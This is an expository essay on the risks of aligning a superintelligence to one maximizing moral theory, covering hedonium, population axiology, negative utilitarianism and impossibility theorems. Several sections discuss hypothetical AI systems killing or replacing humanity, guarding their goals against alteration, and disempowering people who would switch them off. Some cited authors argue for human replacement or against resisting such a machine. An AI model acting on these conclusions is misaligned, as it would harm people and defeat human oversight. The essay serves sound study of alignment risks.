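# Risks of aligning superintelligence to a single maximizing moral theory

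## What it means to give a superintelligence one moral theory

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. One seemingly safe way to design such a system is to give it an ethical theory as its final goal and have it do as much good as it can. Utilitarianism, the view that people should always promote overall wellbeing, is the usual candidate because it comes closest to specifying a quantity that a machine could increase. Critics fear that a machine that competently and faithfully pursued this goal would remake the world into one almost nobody would choose. Some utilitarians reply that such a world might be far better than the present one, and that human distaste for it is poor evidence against it.

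Recent AI progress has made the question less remote. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Anthropic's rival OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*).

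### The ranking, the rule and the power

The proposal combines an axiology, an instruction to maximize, and enough power to carry out the instruction. An axiology is the part of a moral theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that any plausible ethical theory includes one, even theories that hold some acts wrong however much good they do. Maximizing means always choosing the option with the highest expected value on a given ranking. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option saves 100 lives in expectation and the second saves 75, so a maximizer chooses the first.

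A case in the same chapter shows that a theory's ranking of outcomes does not settle which acts it permits. Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 people at an even greater one. Suppose she accepts the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and that saving the 1,000 is best even after subtracting her sacrifice. If she must maximize, saving 999 is wrong, and so is saving nobody. If she may satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best, she may save 999, even though she still ranks the outcomes the same way.

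Suppose the larger rescue requires Sophie to kill a bystander but still leaves more people alive. A side constraint, a rule against certain acts whatever their results, forbids this rescue. Sophie can obey the constraint and still believe that the forbidden outcome is better. In *Value Theory* (2014), Hurka describes one way to make sense of this, in which the value of life gives people a duty to protect it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. A different theory could keep the instruction to maximize but rank outcomes differently. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off might rank saving the 999 first, if they are the poorer group.

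Moral philosophers rarely had to think about how much power an agent has. Sophie will do roughly the same things under all of these rules if she can save at most three people, but not if she controls most of the matter and energy within reach. In that case, whether she aims for "enough" or "the most" determines whether anything is left for purposes that her ranking omits.

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick accepted the ranking and the rule together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates their position into eleven claims, including maximizing, and most pairs of these claims are logically independent. Someone can therefore accept a good argument for the total view and still object to what a maximizing machine would do, or to building one.

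Utilitarians have mostly offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, and have told people not to calculate with it from day to day. They recommend ordinary rules against lying, stealing and killing, because people who try to compute the best act make mistakes. *Types of Utilitarianism* reports that no one, including Bentham and Sidgwick, is known to have defended constant calculation. A machine with the theory as its final goal might well calculate constantly, and the argument against doing so, human error, weakens as the machine gets better at calculating.

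### What goes into the ranking

Whoever writes down an axiology has to decide what makes a life go well and how to combine many lives into one score. On the first question, the main divide is between monism, the view that only one kind of thing is good in itself, and pluralism, the view that several are. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, counts two familiar theories as monist. Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good for a being, and suffering the only thing bad. On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes better just when the person gets what she wants. Pluralists list several goods, and the philosopher James Griffin's list is roughly accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Heathwood still classes a theory with such a list as monist if every item is good because it is a rational aim, since a single feature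 then makes them all good.

A machine's goal could be a single moral theory that isn't monist. Its designers could fix weights for friendship, knowledge and pleasure, and tell it to maximize the weighted sum. They would still have given it one ranking, and chosen a theory for it despite their own moral uncertainty, meaning that they don't know which moral theory is right.

On combining lives, Greaves gives formulas for the leading views. Let *N* be the number of people who ever live and *w* their average lifetime wellbeing, with zero as the point at which a life becomes worth living. On the total view an outcome's value is *N* × *w*. On the average view it is just *w*. On a critical-level view it is *N* × (*w* − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level, usually above zero, that a new life must exceed before it improves the world. Consider a small population of very happy people and a larger one whose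 lives are only modestly good:

| View | A: 1,000 people at 80 | B: 10,000 people at 10 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80,000 | 100,000 | B |
| Average | 80 | 10 | A |
| Critical level, *c* = 1 | 79,000 | 90,000 | B |
| Critical level, *c* = 12 | 68,000 | −20,000 | A |

The critical-level verdict reverses when *c* passes about 2.2. At *c* = 12, the theory ranks population B below having no people at all, although everyone in B has a life worth living. The facts about A and B don't determine which row a machine should use.

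Philosophers have not found a population axiology that everyone can accept, and the impossibility theorems that Greaves surveys explain why. They prove that no axiology can satisfy all of certain sets of conditions that each seem compelling. Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology seems to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. That is uncomfortable for someone writing a journal article, but the designers of a machine that will apply the choice everywhere must knowingly build in something they find hard to believe.

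### Loading a theory and following it

Suppose a company tries to build a hedonist machine. It might end up with one that runs up a reward counter whether or not anyone feels pleasure, a fault that better engineering could fix. It might also succeed, and get a machine that understands hedonism as well as any philosopher does, adopts it, and produces as much pleasure as physics allows. Better engineering would only make this second machine follow hedonism more closely, and whether the world it produces is a disaster depends on whether hedonism is true, or close enough to true. Most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, concerns machines that fail to pursue the intended goal. The risks of a single maximizing theory are those that remain when the machine does pursue it.

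The standard argument that a superintelligence could have maximizing one moral theory as its final goal comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use that skill to make paperclips, count the grains of sand on a beach or maximize the sum of pleasure. He adds that the thesis is about what is possible, and that giving a real system a chosen goal may still be hard. He also argues that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals from alteration, since a later self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. A moral theory given to a system early may therefore remain its goal.

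The natural objection is that a mind far better than ours at everything else would also be better at ethics, and would find the right answer whatever its makers had told it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that smarter AI will be more moral. Some writers openly defend a version of it. The paperclip story depends on an absolute separation of intelligence from values, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects as unrealistic. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are objective and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will come to follow those truths whether or not its designers want it to.

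In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about its results. A machine might write excellent ethics papers and have no motive to act on them. He also considers an argument from Olle Häggström. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily motivates one to do it, the superintelligence would act on them. Both premises have support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motive. But Dung reads that link as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the link implies only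 that the machine was not sincerely judging, which does nothing to protect the people it kills.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that nobody can write a complex goal out in code, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goals, and that the best way to learn them is to make its beliefs and aims cohere. Software that can copy and alter itself has no sharp boundary between its own future versions and other agents, so it would end up reconciling its makers' aims, and then everyone's, with its own. He thinks this is close to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he concedes that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify in advance. A monist theory seems to be that kind of goal, if someone could define its one good precisely.

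Even a superintelligence that discovered the true ethics might not produce a world people like. Dung remarks that a morally adequate machine might bring about human extinction if that were the morally good outcome, and that we probably ought not to resist if so. The objection to orthogonality offers protection against wrong theories, but not against a correct theory whose conclusions nearly everyone finds repellent.

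### The golem genie

The best-known illustration of a moral theory followed to the letter comes from *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone states to it. Once it has a theory, the choice cannot be undone. Muehlhauser and Helm call this being a golem genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, with results its master did not intend.

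The genie has two properties that matter. It has what they call superpower, so it reaches its goals by efficient means that people would not expect, and it has literalness, so it acts on precise specifications and ignores common sense. Give it a hedonistic form of utilitarianism and it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. (Matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources has the name hedonium.)

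Muehlhauser and Helm meant the story to prompt the intuition that no moral theory yet devised would produce a universe we want if it were implemented everywhere, but they do not claim to have proved this. They list more than a dozen theories they had no space to examine and invite readers to try them. They also see promise in one family of theories, which would have the machine satisfy the desires people would have if they knew more and had reflected longer.

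Muehlhauser and Helm's cases show two different problems with a machine that takes a moral theory literally. In one case, the designers define pleasure as whatever functions as a reward signal, and the machine makes trillions of tiny minds that each push a number as high as it will go. A hedonist can reject that outcome because a high number may involve no pleasure at all, which means the designers wrote down the wrong theory. The endless loop of real bliss is harder for her to reject. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that our negative reaction to it suggests pleasure is not the only thing we value. That seems right about what people value, but it may not count against hedonism, because many utilitarians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, don't trust moral intuitions about cases so far from the ones that shaped those intuitions.

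The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the argument premise by premise in two posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He presents it as a reply to the view that programming a superintelligence with the best available morality removes the danger. In the second post, the first central premise is that if the best available moral values or rules have disastrous implications when followed strictly, a superintelligence will probably bring about a world that realises those implications. The second is that the best available accounts do have at least one such implication. The conclusion is that even a superintelligence with the best available morality is likely to turn out badly. A separate argument is that machines that learn their values from examples may generalise wrongly or meet situations unlike any they learned from. That argument concerns failure to learn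 the intended values, so it would hold even if some moral theory were flawless.

Danaher says he does not know enough about programming to judge whether real AI would be so literal, and he relays a critic's suggestion that developers would stop work on a system that behaved bizarrely. He also questions the standard of proof. Philosophers, he observes, tend to reject a theory over a single counterexample in some far-fetched possible world, and people who warn of AI doom use a similarly severe test. He can see a defence of that severity, since a vastly powerful machine might eventually bring about any physically possible world.

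That defence is too generous to the argument. A maximizer pursues whichever reachable outcome scores highest, so a theory can have an ugly implication in some unusual case that a maximizer would never bring about. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of a strict duty to keep a lunch date, even if that means driving past a car crash. This is a fair objection to the duty, but it doesn't describe a ruined universe. The bliss loop is different because a hedonist would rank it at or near the top. "At least one disastrous implication" is therefore not enough to make Danaher's conclusion likely. The disaster has to be the outcome the theory ranks first when resources are nearly unlimited, and that has to be checked for each theory.

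## What the main moral theories would recommend if pursued without limit

### Hedonism and the total view

Hedonism combined with the total view is the easiest theory to work through because it leaves a machine little to decide. Whose pleasure it is doesn't matter, so a machine with finite matter and energy scores highest by turning all of it into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

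Humans are very unlikely to be the most efficient source of pleasure. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, people have limited lifespans and a limited capacity for joy, and they need complex conditions to flourish. Machine minds may not share these limits. The human brain also uses only about a fifth of the body's energy, and much of what it does has nothing to do with pleasure.

The theory does count the people the machine would kill. Suppose eight billion people each have fifty good years left, or 400 billion good years in total. On this theory, killing them is right if the resources they would have used can supply more than 400 billion equally good years in some other form. A superintelligence that can design minds from scratch could probably supply far more. The size of the universe doesn't affect this argument, because the comparison includes only the resources humans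 would have used.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes a paradise with no suffering, in which someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing is slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, implies that doing so would be right, even though the gain is small.

Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, assumes that one superintelligence could feel more happiness than all humans together. If it enjoyed making paperclips, it might then be right to let it use human bodies as material. The same would apply if it enjoyed torturing people. But a hedonist maximizer would have no reason to build a superintelligence that enjoys torture, because an equally happy one without victims would produce a better balance of happiness over suffering. Allowing the torture would be best only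 if no better option were available.

### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom discussed this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) while considering two proposals that would spare designers from choosing a moral theory. Under "moral rightness", the AI works out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and does it. Under "moral permissibility", the AI considers only morally permissible actions and picks the one humanity would prefer if it knew more and had thought longer. The second proposal is supposed to be less demanding, since it uses morality only to rule out wrong acts and leaves the choice among the rest to people.

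If hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, according to Bostrom in passages quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014). Barring ties, only one act is therefore permissible. Both proposals would then lead to hedonium, and Bostrom says that we would probably all die.

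Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI would turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium except for a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into something better. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure, so the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms". Bostrom leans towards this option. He grants that choosing it means not always putting morality first, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

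Häggström disagrees, and by the hedonist's own standard he is right. If Bostrom were writing the last lines of the program and had to pick between the two worlds, the other galaxies would become hedonium either way, so only the Milky Way would matter to the choice. Häggström supposes that making it a preserve would give 10^24 beings who thrive for trillions of years, while turning it into hedonium would give 10^45 even happier beings for about as long. Choosing the preserve would therefore prevent 10^21 happier beings from existing for each of its inhabitants. A total-view maximizer adds up wellbeing, so it would not matter that the loss is a tiny fraction of the whole. Häggström compares the fractional argument to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he would also be inclined to choose the preserve, and might even be seduced by the argument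 he condemns, but he doubts that a person who chooses it is giving morality much weight.

In *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading group led by Katja Grace (2015), a commenter called diegocaleiro found this "profoundly uncaring". He argued that the builders would still be morally uncertain, that people have more reason to build the AI well if they get a share of the result, and that in an infinite universe a finite loss might make no difference. The last argument is too broad, since, as another member replied, it would mean that no finite act matters. The other two are better reasons for a preserve, but neither makes it the best outcome according to hedonism. Moral uncertainty is a reason not to rely on hedonism alone, and the promise of a share is a reason to make a deal before the AI exists.

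### The case for being replaced

Some philosophers welcome the replacement of humanity. Knutsson translates a passage by the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that wiser and more peaceful beings will take our place, first genetically improved people and then artificial intelligences. Tännsjö imagines a starry sky in which each light is a blissful robot. He seems to envision a gradual replacement, and Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö defends killing.

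The most careful defence, Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, doesn't assume utilitarianism. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing and human faults such as cruelty. His moral premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those future beings are.

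Shiller supports that premise with a more widely accepted one, that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own gain. The people who suffer from the damage may exist only because of the policies that caused it, since different policies would have led to different people being born. If their interests still give us a reason not to cause the damage, Shiller argues, it is hard to explain why the interests of possible happier beings don't give us a reason to create them. Human lives use land, energy and materials that could support better artificial lives. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction once such lives are possible.

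Shiller sets limits on replacing humans with artificial descendants. He argues that nobody should impose the change by force or be expected to commit suicide, and that people may keep a right to have natural children. Each generation could be smaller than the last and live alongside artificial descendants. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only the "good and decent thing".

He answers three objections. If struggle and imperfection make life richer, designers can give artificial beings the right amount of both, whereas it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had that amount. If medicine could perfect humans instead, their bodies would still take a lot of resources to maintain. And if variety is valuable, artificial beings could differ from one another more than humans do, with a "token number" of humans kept in small communities, a much smaller preserve than Bostrom's.

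Someone can accept all this and still reject hedonium. Shiller's successors might write novels and fall in love, and he agrees that something would be lost if identical creatures took over all of Earth's resources, however good their lives. His argument also depends on existing people suffering little harm. A maximizer doesn't need that condition, because it can offset any harm to them with a larger gain elsewhere. Shiller acknowledges that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The weakest is probably the assumption about consciousness, which he doesn't try to prove, and the extinction would benefit nobody if the successors felt nothing.

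### Minimising suffering

Negative utilitarianism, as Knutsson defines it, requires only that we minimise suffering. It gives happiness no weight, so no future can be better than one without suffering, and the surest way to reach such a future is to ensure that nobody who can suffer exists. This implication holds even for a paradise where people occasionally have a mild, brief pain. Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 as a problem for a similar theory of his own, and R. N. Smart published a version in English in 1958.

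Knutsson doubts that killing everyone would be the best act for a negative utilitarian in practice. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer. If all life on Earth died, sentient beings could evolve again, or another civilisation might spread through space and cause more suffering than ours would. Using an AI to do the killing could be worse still, because the AI might expand beyond Earth and create vast numbers of suffering minds. These are good reasons for a human to hold back, but they are much weaker for a superintelligence that reliably follows the theory, because it could remain afterwards to stop sentient life from returning, and travel through space to end it elsewhere.

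*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) describes a similar outcome from a friendlier starting point. Anti-natalism is the view that people should not have children because coming into existence is bad. The superintelligence in this scenario respects human interests and knows that people value happiness highly. It then discovers that the lives of biological creatures almost never contain as much happiness as suffering, and that an evolved "existence bias" hides this from them. It also concludes that people's own values, once made consistent, put reducing suffering above increasing happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet.

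If human lives were negative but a superintelligence could build minds whose lives were positive, the total view would recommend replacing humans with those minds. It would recommend an empty universe only if every possible sentient life were negative. Häggström raises this possibility in a footnote and thinks nobody can rule it out. Metzinger's machine therefore needs its second conclusion, about values, as well as the discovery about biological lives.

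Metzinger offers the story as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability. He says that his claim about the balance of biological lives may be false, and that the machine might instead redesign our brains to make life worth living. The anti-natalists he describes want humanity to end peacefully by not reproducing. A machine that strictly minimized suffering might choose a quick and painless end instead, because a gradual one would allow decades more suffering.

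Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* argues that the machine's verdict depends on how its designers defined ethics for it. A system that infers values from people's behaviour would never conclude that their wish to go on living is a bias. A system that works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent might, but there are many ways to work that out. This is a good reason not to treat the machine's conclusion as a discovery about ethics, though it doesn't make the machine less dangerous if somebody builds it.

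Many utilitarians regard these implications of negative utilitarianism as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that they are mistaken, because traditional utilitarianism also recommends killing everyone when the replacements would be happier. He finds this recommendation more objectionable. People often accept killing that prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but few accept killing to make room for extra happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, as granting that many common objections to it have counterparts against the traditional theory.

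Knutsson goes further and denies that positive wellbeing exists. He reports that he has never noticed an experience that felt better than neutral, and that he has mainly felt relief at moments of great accomplishment. Most people would describe their lives differently, and he concedes that the disagreement may be about how to label experiences. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) instead revises the theory, replacing its hedonistic account of value with one based on needs so that it won't require the end of all sentient life.

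### The average view and its relatives

A machine that maximizes average wellbeing would behave differently depending on whom it counts. If it counts only the people alive at a given moment, it can raise the average by killing everyone below it, and repeat this until only the happiest are left. Greaves instead counts everyone who ever lives, so the dead stay in the average and cutting a good life short lowers it.

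The machine would still have a strong preference about who comes next. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average wellbeing of 10. Adding 900 billion beings at 1,000 raises the average to 901. Adding eleven times as many, 9.9 trillion, raises it only to about 990, while adding 900 billion at 1,200 raises it to 1,081. Once the new beings greatly outnumber the old, making each mind happier raises the average more than making more minds, even when the happier minds require far more resources. Ordinary human children would fall far below the average, so the machine would have reason to prevent them. It would also have reason to make living people happier, since they will always count in the average.

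Greaves mentions another problem for the average view, the Sadistic Conclusion. The view can rank adding a few people with terrible lives above adding many people whose lives are good but below average, because the larger group lowers the average more. This is a serious objection to the ranking, but a superintelligence would be unlikely to act on it, because adding neither group scores higher.

Critical-level views would mostly change what kind of minds a machine makes. Tiny minds that each feel a little pleasure would fall below the critical level and lower the score, so the machine would make larger or longer-lived ones instead. Greaves also describes variable-value theories, which give each extra life less weight as the population grows. They come close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones, such as those a machine that could fill galaxies would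 be dealing with.

### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

Preference utilitarianism, which tells an agent to satisfy preferences, looks safer, because people prefer not to become hedonium. A guest post on the website Reducing Suffering defends it as the best theory for machines on roughly these grounds. Critics usually object to giving a machine an ethical theory by describing an awful result that nobody wants. The post argues that a machine that satisfies preferences won't produce such a result, and that people who want to govern themselves will be able to unless stronger preferences conflict with theirs.

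Maximizing preference satisfaction works as long as the population and its preferences stay fixed, but a maximizer could change both. Suppose the score is the total strength of satisfied preferences minus that of frustrated ones, over everyone who ever exists. Humans want things that are hard to provide, such as lasting love or the respect of rivals. The machine could alter them so that they wanted only what they already had. It could also create enormous numbers of minds that each strongly wanted something trivial, such as for seven to be a prime number. The machine would count the objections of people alive today, but it could outweigh them by creating enough new minds.

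The version in the post may not require creating new minds. It gives some moral standing to everything that acts towards goals, with mice below humans and bacteria below mice. Earth has about 10^30 bacteria, so they would outweigh humanity if each one's interest in surviving counted for more than about 10^-20 as much as a human's.

The obvious fix is to count only the preferences that people have now. Greaves considers a related theory that counts only the wellbeing of people who already exist. That theory ranks a future population in bliss no higher than one in hell if nobody in either population has been born yet. Counting only current preferences has less extreme results, because people alive now care what happens to their descendants. But it would protect future people only to the extent that the present generation cared about them.

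### Maximizing rights or duties

A theory of rights has no obvious quantity for a machine to maximize. A duty not to kill, for example, divides acts into forbidden and allowed ones, and an agent that has killed nobody already obeys it fully. A designer who wants a maximizer has to choose a quantity, and each choice changes the theory.

One theory would have the machine minimize the total number of rights violations, whoever commits them. Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it because it permits violating one person's rights to prevent more violations elsewhere. Pursued without limit, it resembles negative utilitarianism, because nobody's rights are violated if there are no people. Killing everyone would itself violate the rights of eight billion people, but at half a million murders a year, humanity would commit as many violations in 16,000 years. A machine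 that could watch and restrain everyone might reach a lower total without killing, depending on whether restraint also counted as a violation.

Another candidate is the number of violations that the machine itself commits. If inaction never violates a right, the machine can keep this number at zero by switching itself off. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether inaction can violate a right. One pointed out that an agent with perfect foresight would find that every act, and also doing nothing, eventually harms someone. Another replied that doing nothing is always allowed, because the agent doesn't cause the harm that follows. The post on Reducing Suffering casts doubt on whether designers could define this distinction precisely for a mind that doesn't think about causes as humans do. It adds that people facing a very powerful machine would care no more about its good intentions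 than about a thunderstorm's.

The most natural reading of a duty-based theory treats duties as limits on how the machine pursues some other goal. Those limits would stop a hedonist machine from killing people, but they might not stop it from turning every other galaxy into hedonium, or from persuading humans to have fewer children until no humans were left, which is close to what Shiller recommends. How much the machine left for humanity would depend on which rights its designers had listed.

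### Whether some other ranking would do better

Someone might conclude that these theories are all too simple and that a better one would avoid such verdicts. A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius limits how much better a ranking of populations can be. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents it as four conditions, each of which sounds hard to deny:

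- **Quality.** There is at least one population of equally and very happy people that is at least as good as any population, of whatever size, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take a happy group and any two lower levels of wellbeing. If enough people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone, the happy group included, to live at the middle level.
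- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose that P below is the population that must exist under the first condition, and that lives at wellbeing levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living.

| Population | Who lives | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
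| Q | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| R | 100 million at 2 | 200 million | 2 |
| S | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The original million people are better off in Q than in P, and Q adds 99 million lives worth living, so dominance addition implies that Q is not worse than P. Inequality aversion implies that R is at least as good as Q if the group at level 1 is large enough, and that group can be made larger than 99 million if necessary. Egalitarian dominance implies that S is better than R. S is therefore better than P. But everyone in S has a life barely worth living, so quality implies that P is at least as good as S. No consistent ranking that can compare all four populations satisfies all four conditions.

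Each theory violates a different condition. The average view violates dominance addition, as the fall from 100 to 2 shows. If nobody in these populations suffers, negative utilitarianism ranks all four equally, which violates egalitarian dominance. The total view violates quality and so implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

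A machine that followed the total view with fixed resources would create barely happy lives only if they produced the most wellbeing per unit of resources. If an ecstatic mind needs ten times the resources of a barely contented one and feels a thousand times as much pleasure, the machine will make ecstatic minds. The Repugnant Conclusion, the best-known objection to the total view, doesn't predict what such a machine would do, because it compares a population with a larger one without accounting for the resources each would need.

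Eckersley concludes from theorems of this kind that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. A utility function ranks all outcomes in a single order by score, so any machine that has one must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, and the theorems also apply when a formula combines several goals.

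He proposes two kinds of uncertain objective instead. The first is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared. He proves that it must leave open at least two of the comparisons in a cycle like the one above, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. The second assigns probabilities to different rankings. In a cycle of four comparisons, the machine would then have to accept at least a one in four chance of violating one of the conditions.

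The simplest reply is that the theorem shows only that at least one of its conditions is false, so people who have independent reasons to reject one can do so and keep a complete ranking. Greaves observes that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives is a way out of every existing theorem of this kind, because the total view satisfies all their other conditions. Tännsjö and Michael Huemer argue that our revulsion at the conclusion comes from biases. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers and economists, some of whom reject the total view, argue that a theory doesn't have to avoid the conclusion to be adequate.

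Eckersley anticipates this reply and answers that it would be irresponsible to build one of the disputed conclusions into a machine while ethics is so uncertain and there is no political agreement about which to accept. He may well be right, but his argument is about who gets to decide and how sure they are, so it would apply just as much if there were no theorem and people only disagreed about ethics. Giving up axiology would not help either, as Greaves explains, because similar theorems hold for theories that say only which option one ought to choose.

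A machine with an uncertain objective also needs a way to act when its ranking doesn't settle which option is best. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or investigate further, and he admits that none of these is ideal. He also offers two unproved conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could be large, because people who wanted to switch the machine off would threaten nearly every objective it might have.

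## Why most theories favour one kind of life copied many times

A maximizer with a richer idea of a good life than hedonism's probably wouldn't make a more interesting universe than one filled with hedonium. Most rankings of populations favour a monoculture, a future made almost wholly of copies of one or a few kinds of life or experience. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), where he also proposes a ranking that avoids it. He developed the proposal with Christian Tarsney, and their joint paper is still to come. The version he released in April is a draft that he describes as a "first stab" and expects to contain errors.

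### From a varied world to a uniform one

MacAskill compares two worlds with equally vast populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two people are alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two principles that nearly all theories of population accept imply that Homogeneity is better.

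Pareto is the principle that if two worlds contain the same individuals, and someone is better off in the first world while nobody is worse off, the first world is better. Anonymity is the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of wellbeing. Three people are enough to show how the principles combine:

| World | Who lives | Wellbeing | Total | Average |
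|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | A composer, a gardener and a sailor | 100, 97, 95 | 292 | 97.3 |
| Variety, levelled up | The same three people | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Homogeneity | Three copies of the composer | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 100 |

Levelling up helps the gardener and the sailor and harms nobody, so by Pareto the levelled-up world is better than Variety. Homogeneity has the same wellbeing levels as the levelled-up world, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

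The average view also favours Homogeneity over Variety, with an average of 100 against 97.3. With a critical level of 12, Homogeneity scores 264 and Variety 256. On egalitarian views, which count inequality as bad, the copies' perfect equality is a further reason to prefer them. Negative utilitarianism ranks all three worlds equally because nobody in them suffers, so it gives a machine no reason to choose variety either.

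The derivation holds whatever the numbers measure, whether that is pleasure or a weighted mixture of friendship, knowledge and achievement. So a pluralist about wellbeing who accepts both principles will also prefer many copies of whichever life has the best mixture.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter summary objected that if everyone is a copy of the composer, the people she loves don't exist and her relationships are fake, which makes her much worse off on most theories other than hedonism. This is a good objection to copying one person at a time, but a maximizer could copy something larger, such as a village or a whole planet, and keep the relationships inside each copy real. The result would also resemble hedonium less as the copied unit got larger. Another reader, responding to a later post by MacAskill, thought that endless copies of an improved Earth would not be obviously worse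 than a more varied universe.

Until now, societies have rarely had to choose between variety and wellbeing, because attempts to force people to live alike have tended to make them worse off. Digital minds could change that, if they are possible and have wellbeing. A civilisation could search for the design that yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources, then run perfect copies of it for as long as its computers lasted. To get the most wellbeing, it would give no resources even to a design that was 99.99% as efficient, because the same resources would produce slightly more wellbeing if used to run the best design.

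### Whether variety matters in itself

Someone who accepts Pareto and Anonymity can conclude that Homogeneity is better and that our distaste for it is a mistake. MacAskill considers two explanations of the mistake. Variety might be valuable only as a means, because varied societies explore and learn more, or only as a hedge, because nobody knows for certain what is good and a diverse future is more likely to contain some of it. He grants that variety often has both uses, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for them. If variety had no other value, a maximizer would eventually stop needing it. It could stop exploring once it had found the best design, and if it were certain of its theory, it would have nothing to hedge against.

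MacAskill makes his own case by imagining a moment of love or insight far more wonderful than anything humanity has experienced. Another moment would be very slightly better and use the same resources, so the world consists of that moment, relived almost endlessly, and the first never happens. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss. He connects it with the Principle of Plenitude, an old idea that a perfectly good and powerful God would create many forms of worthwhile life, not just the best.

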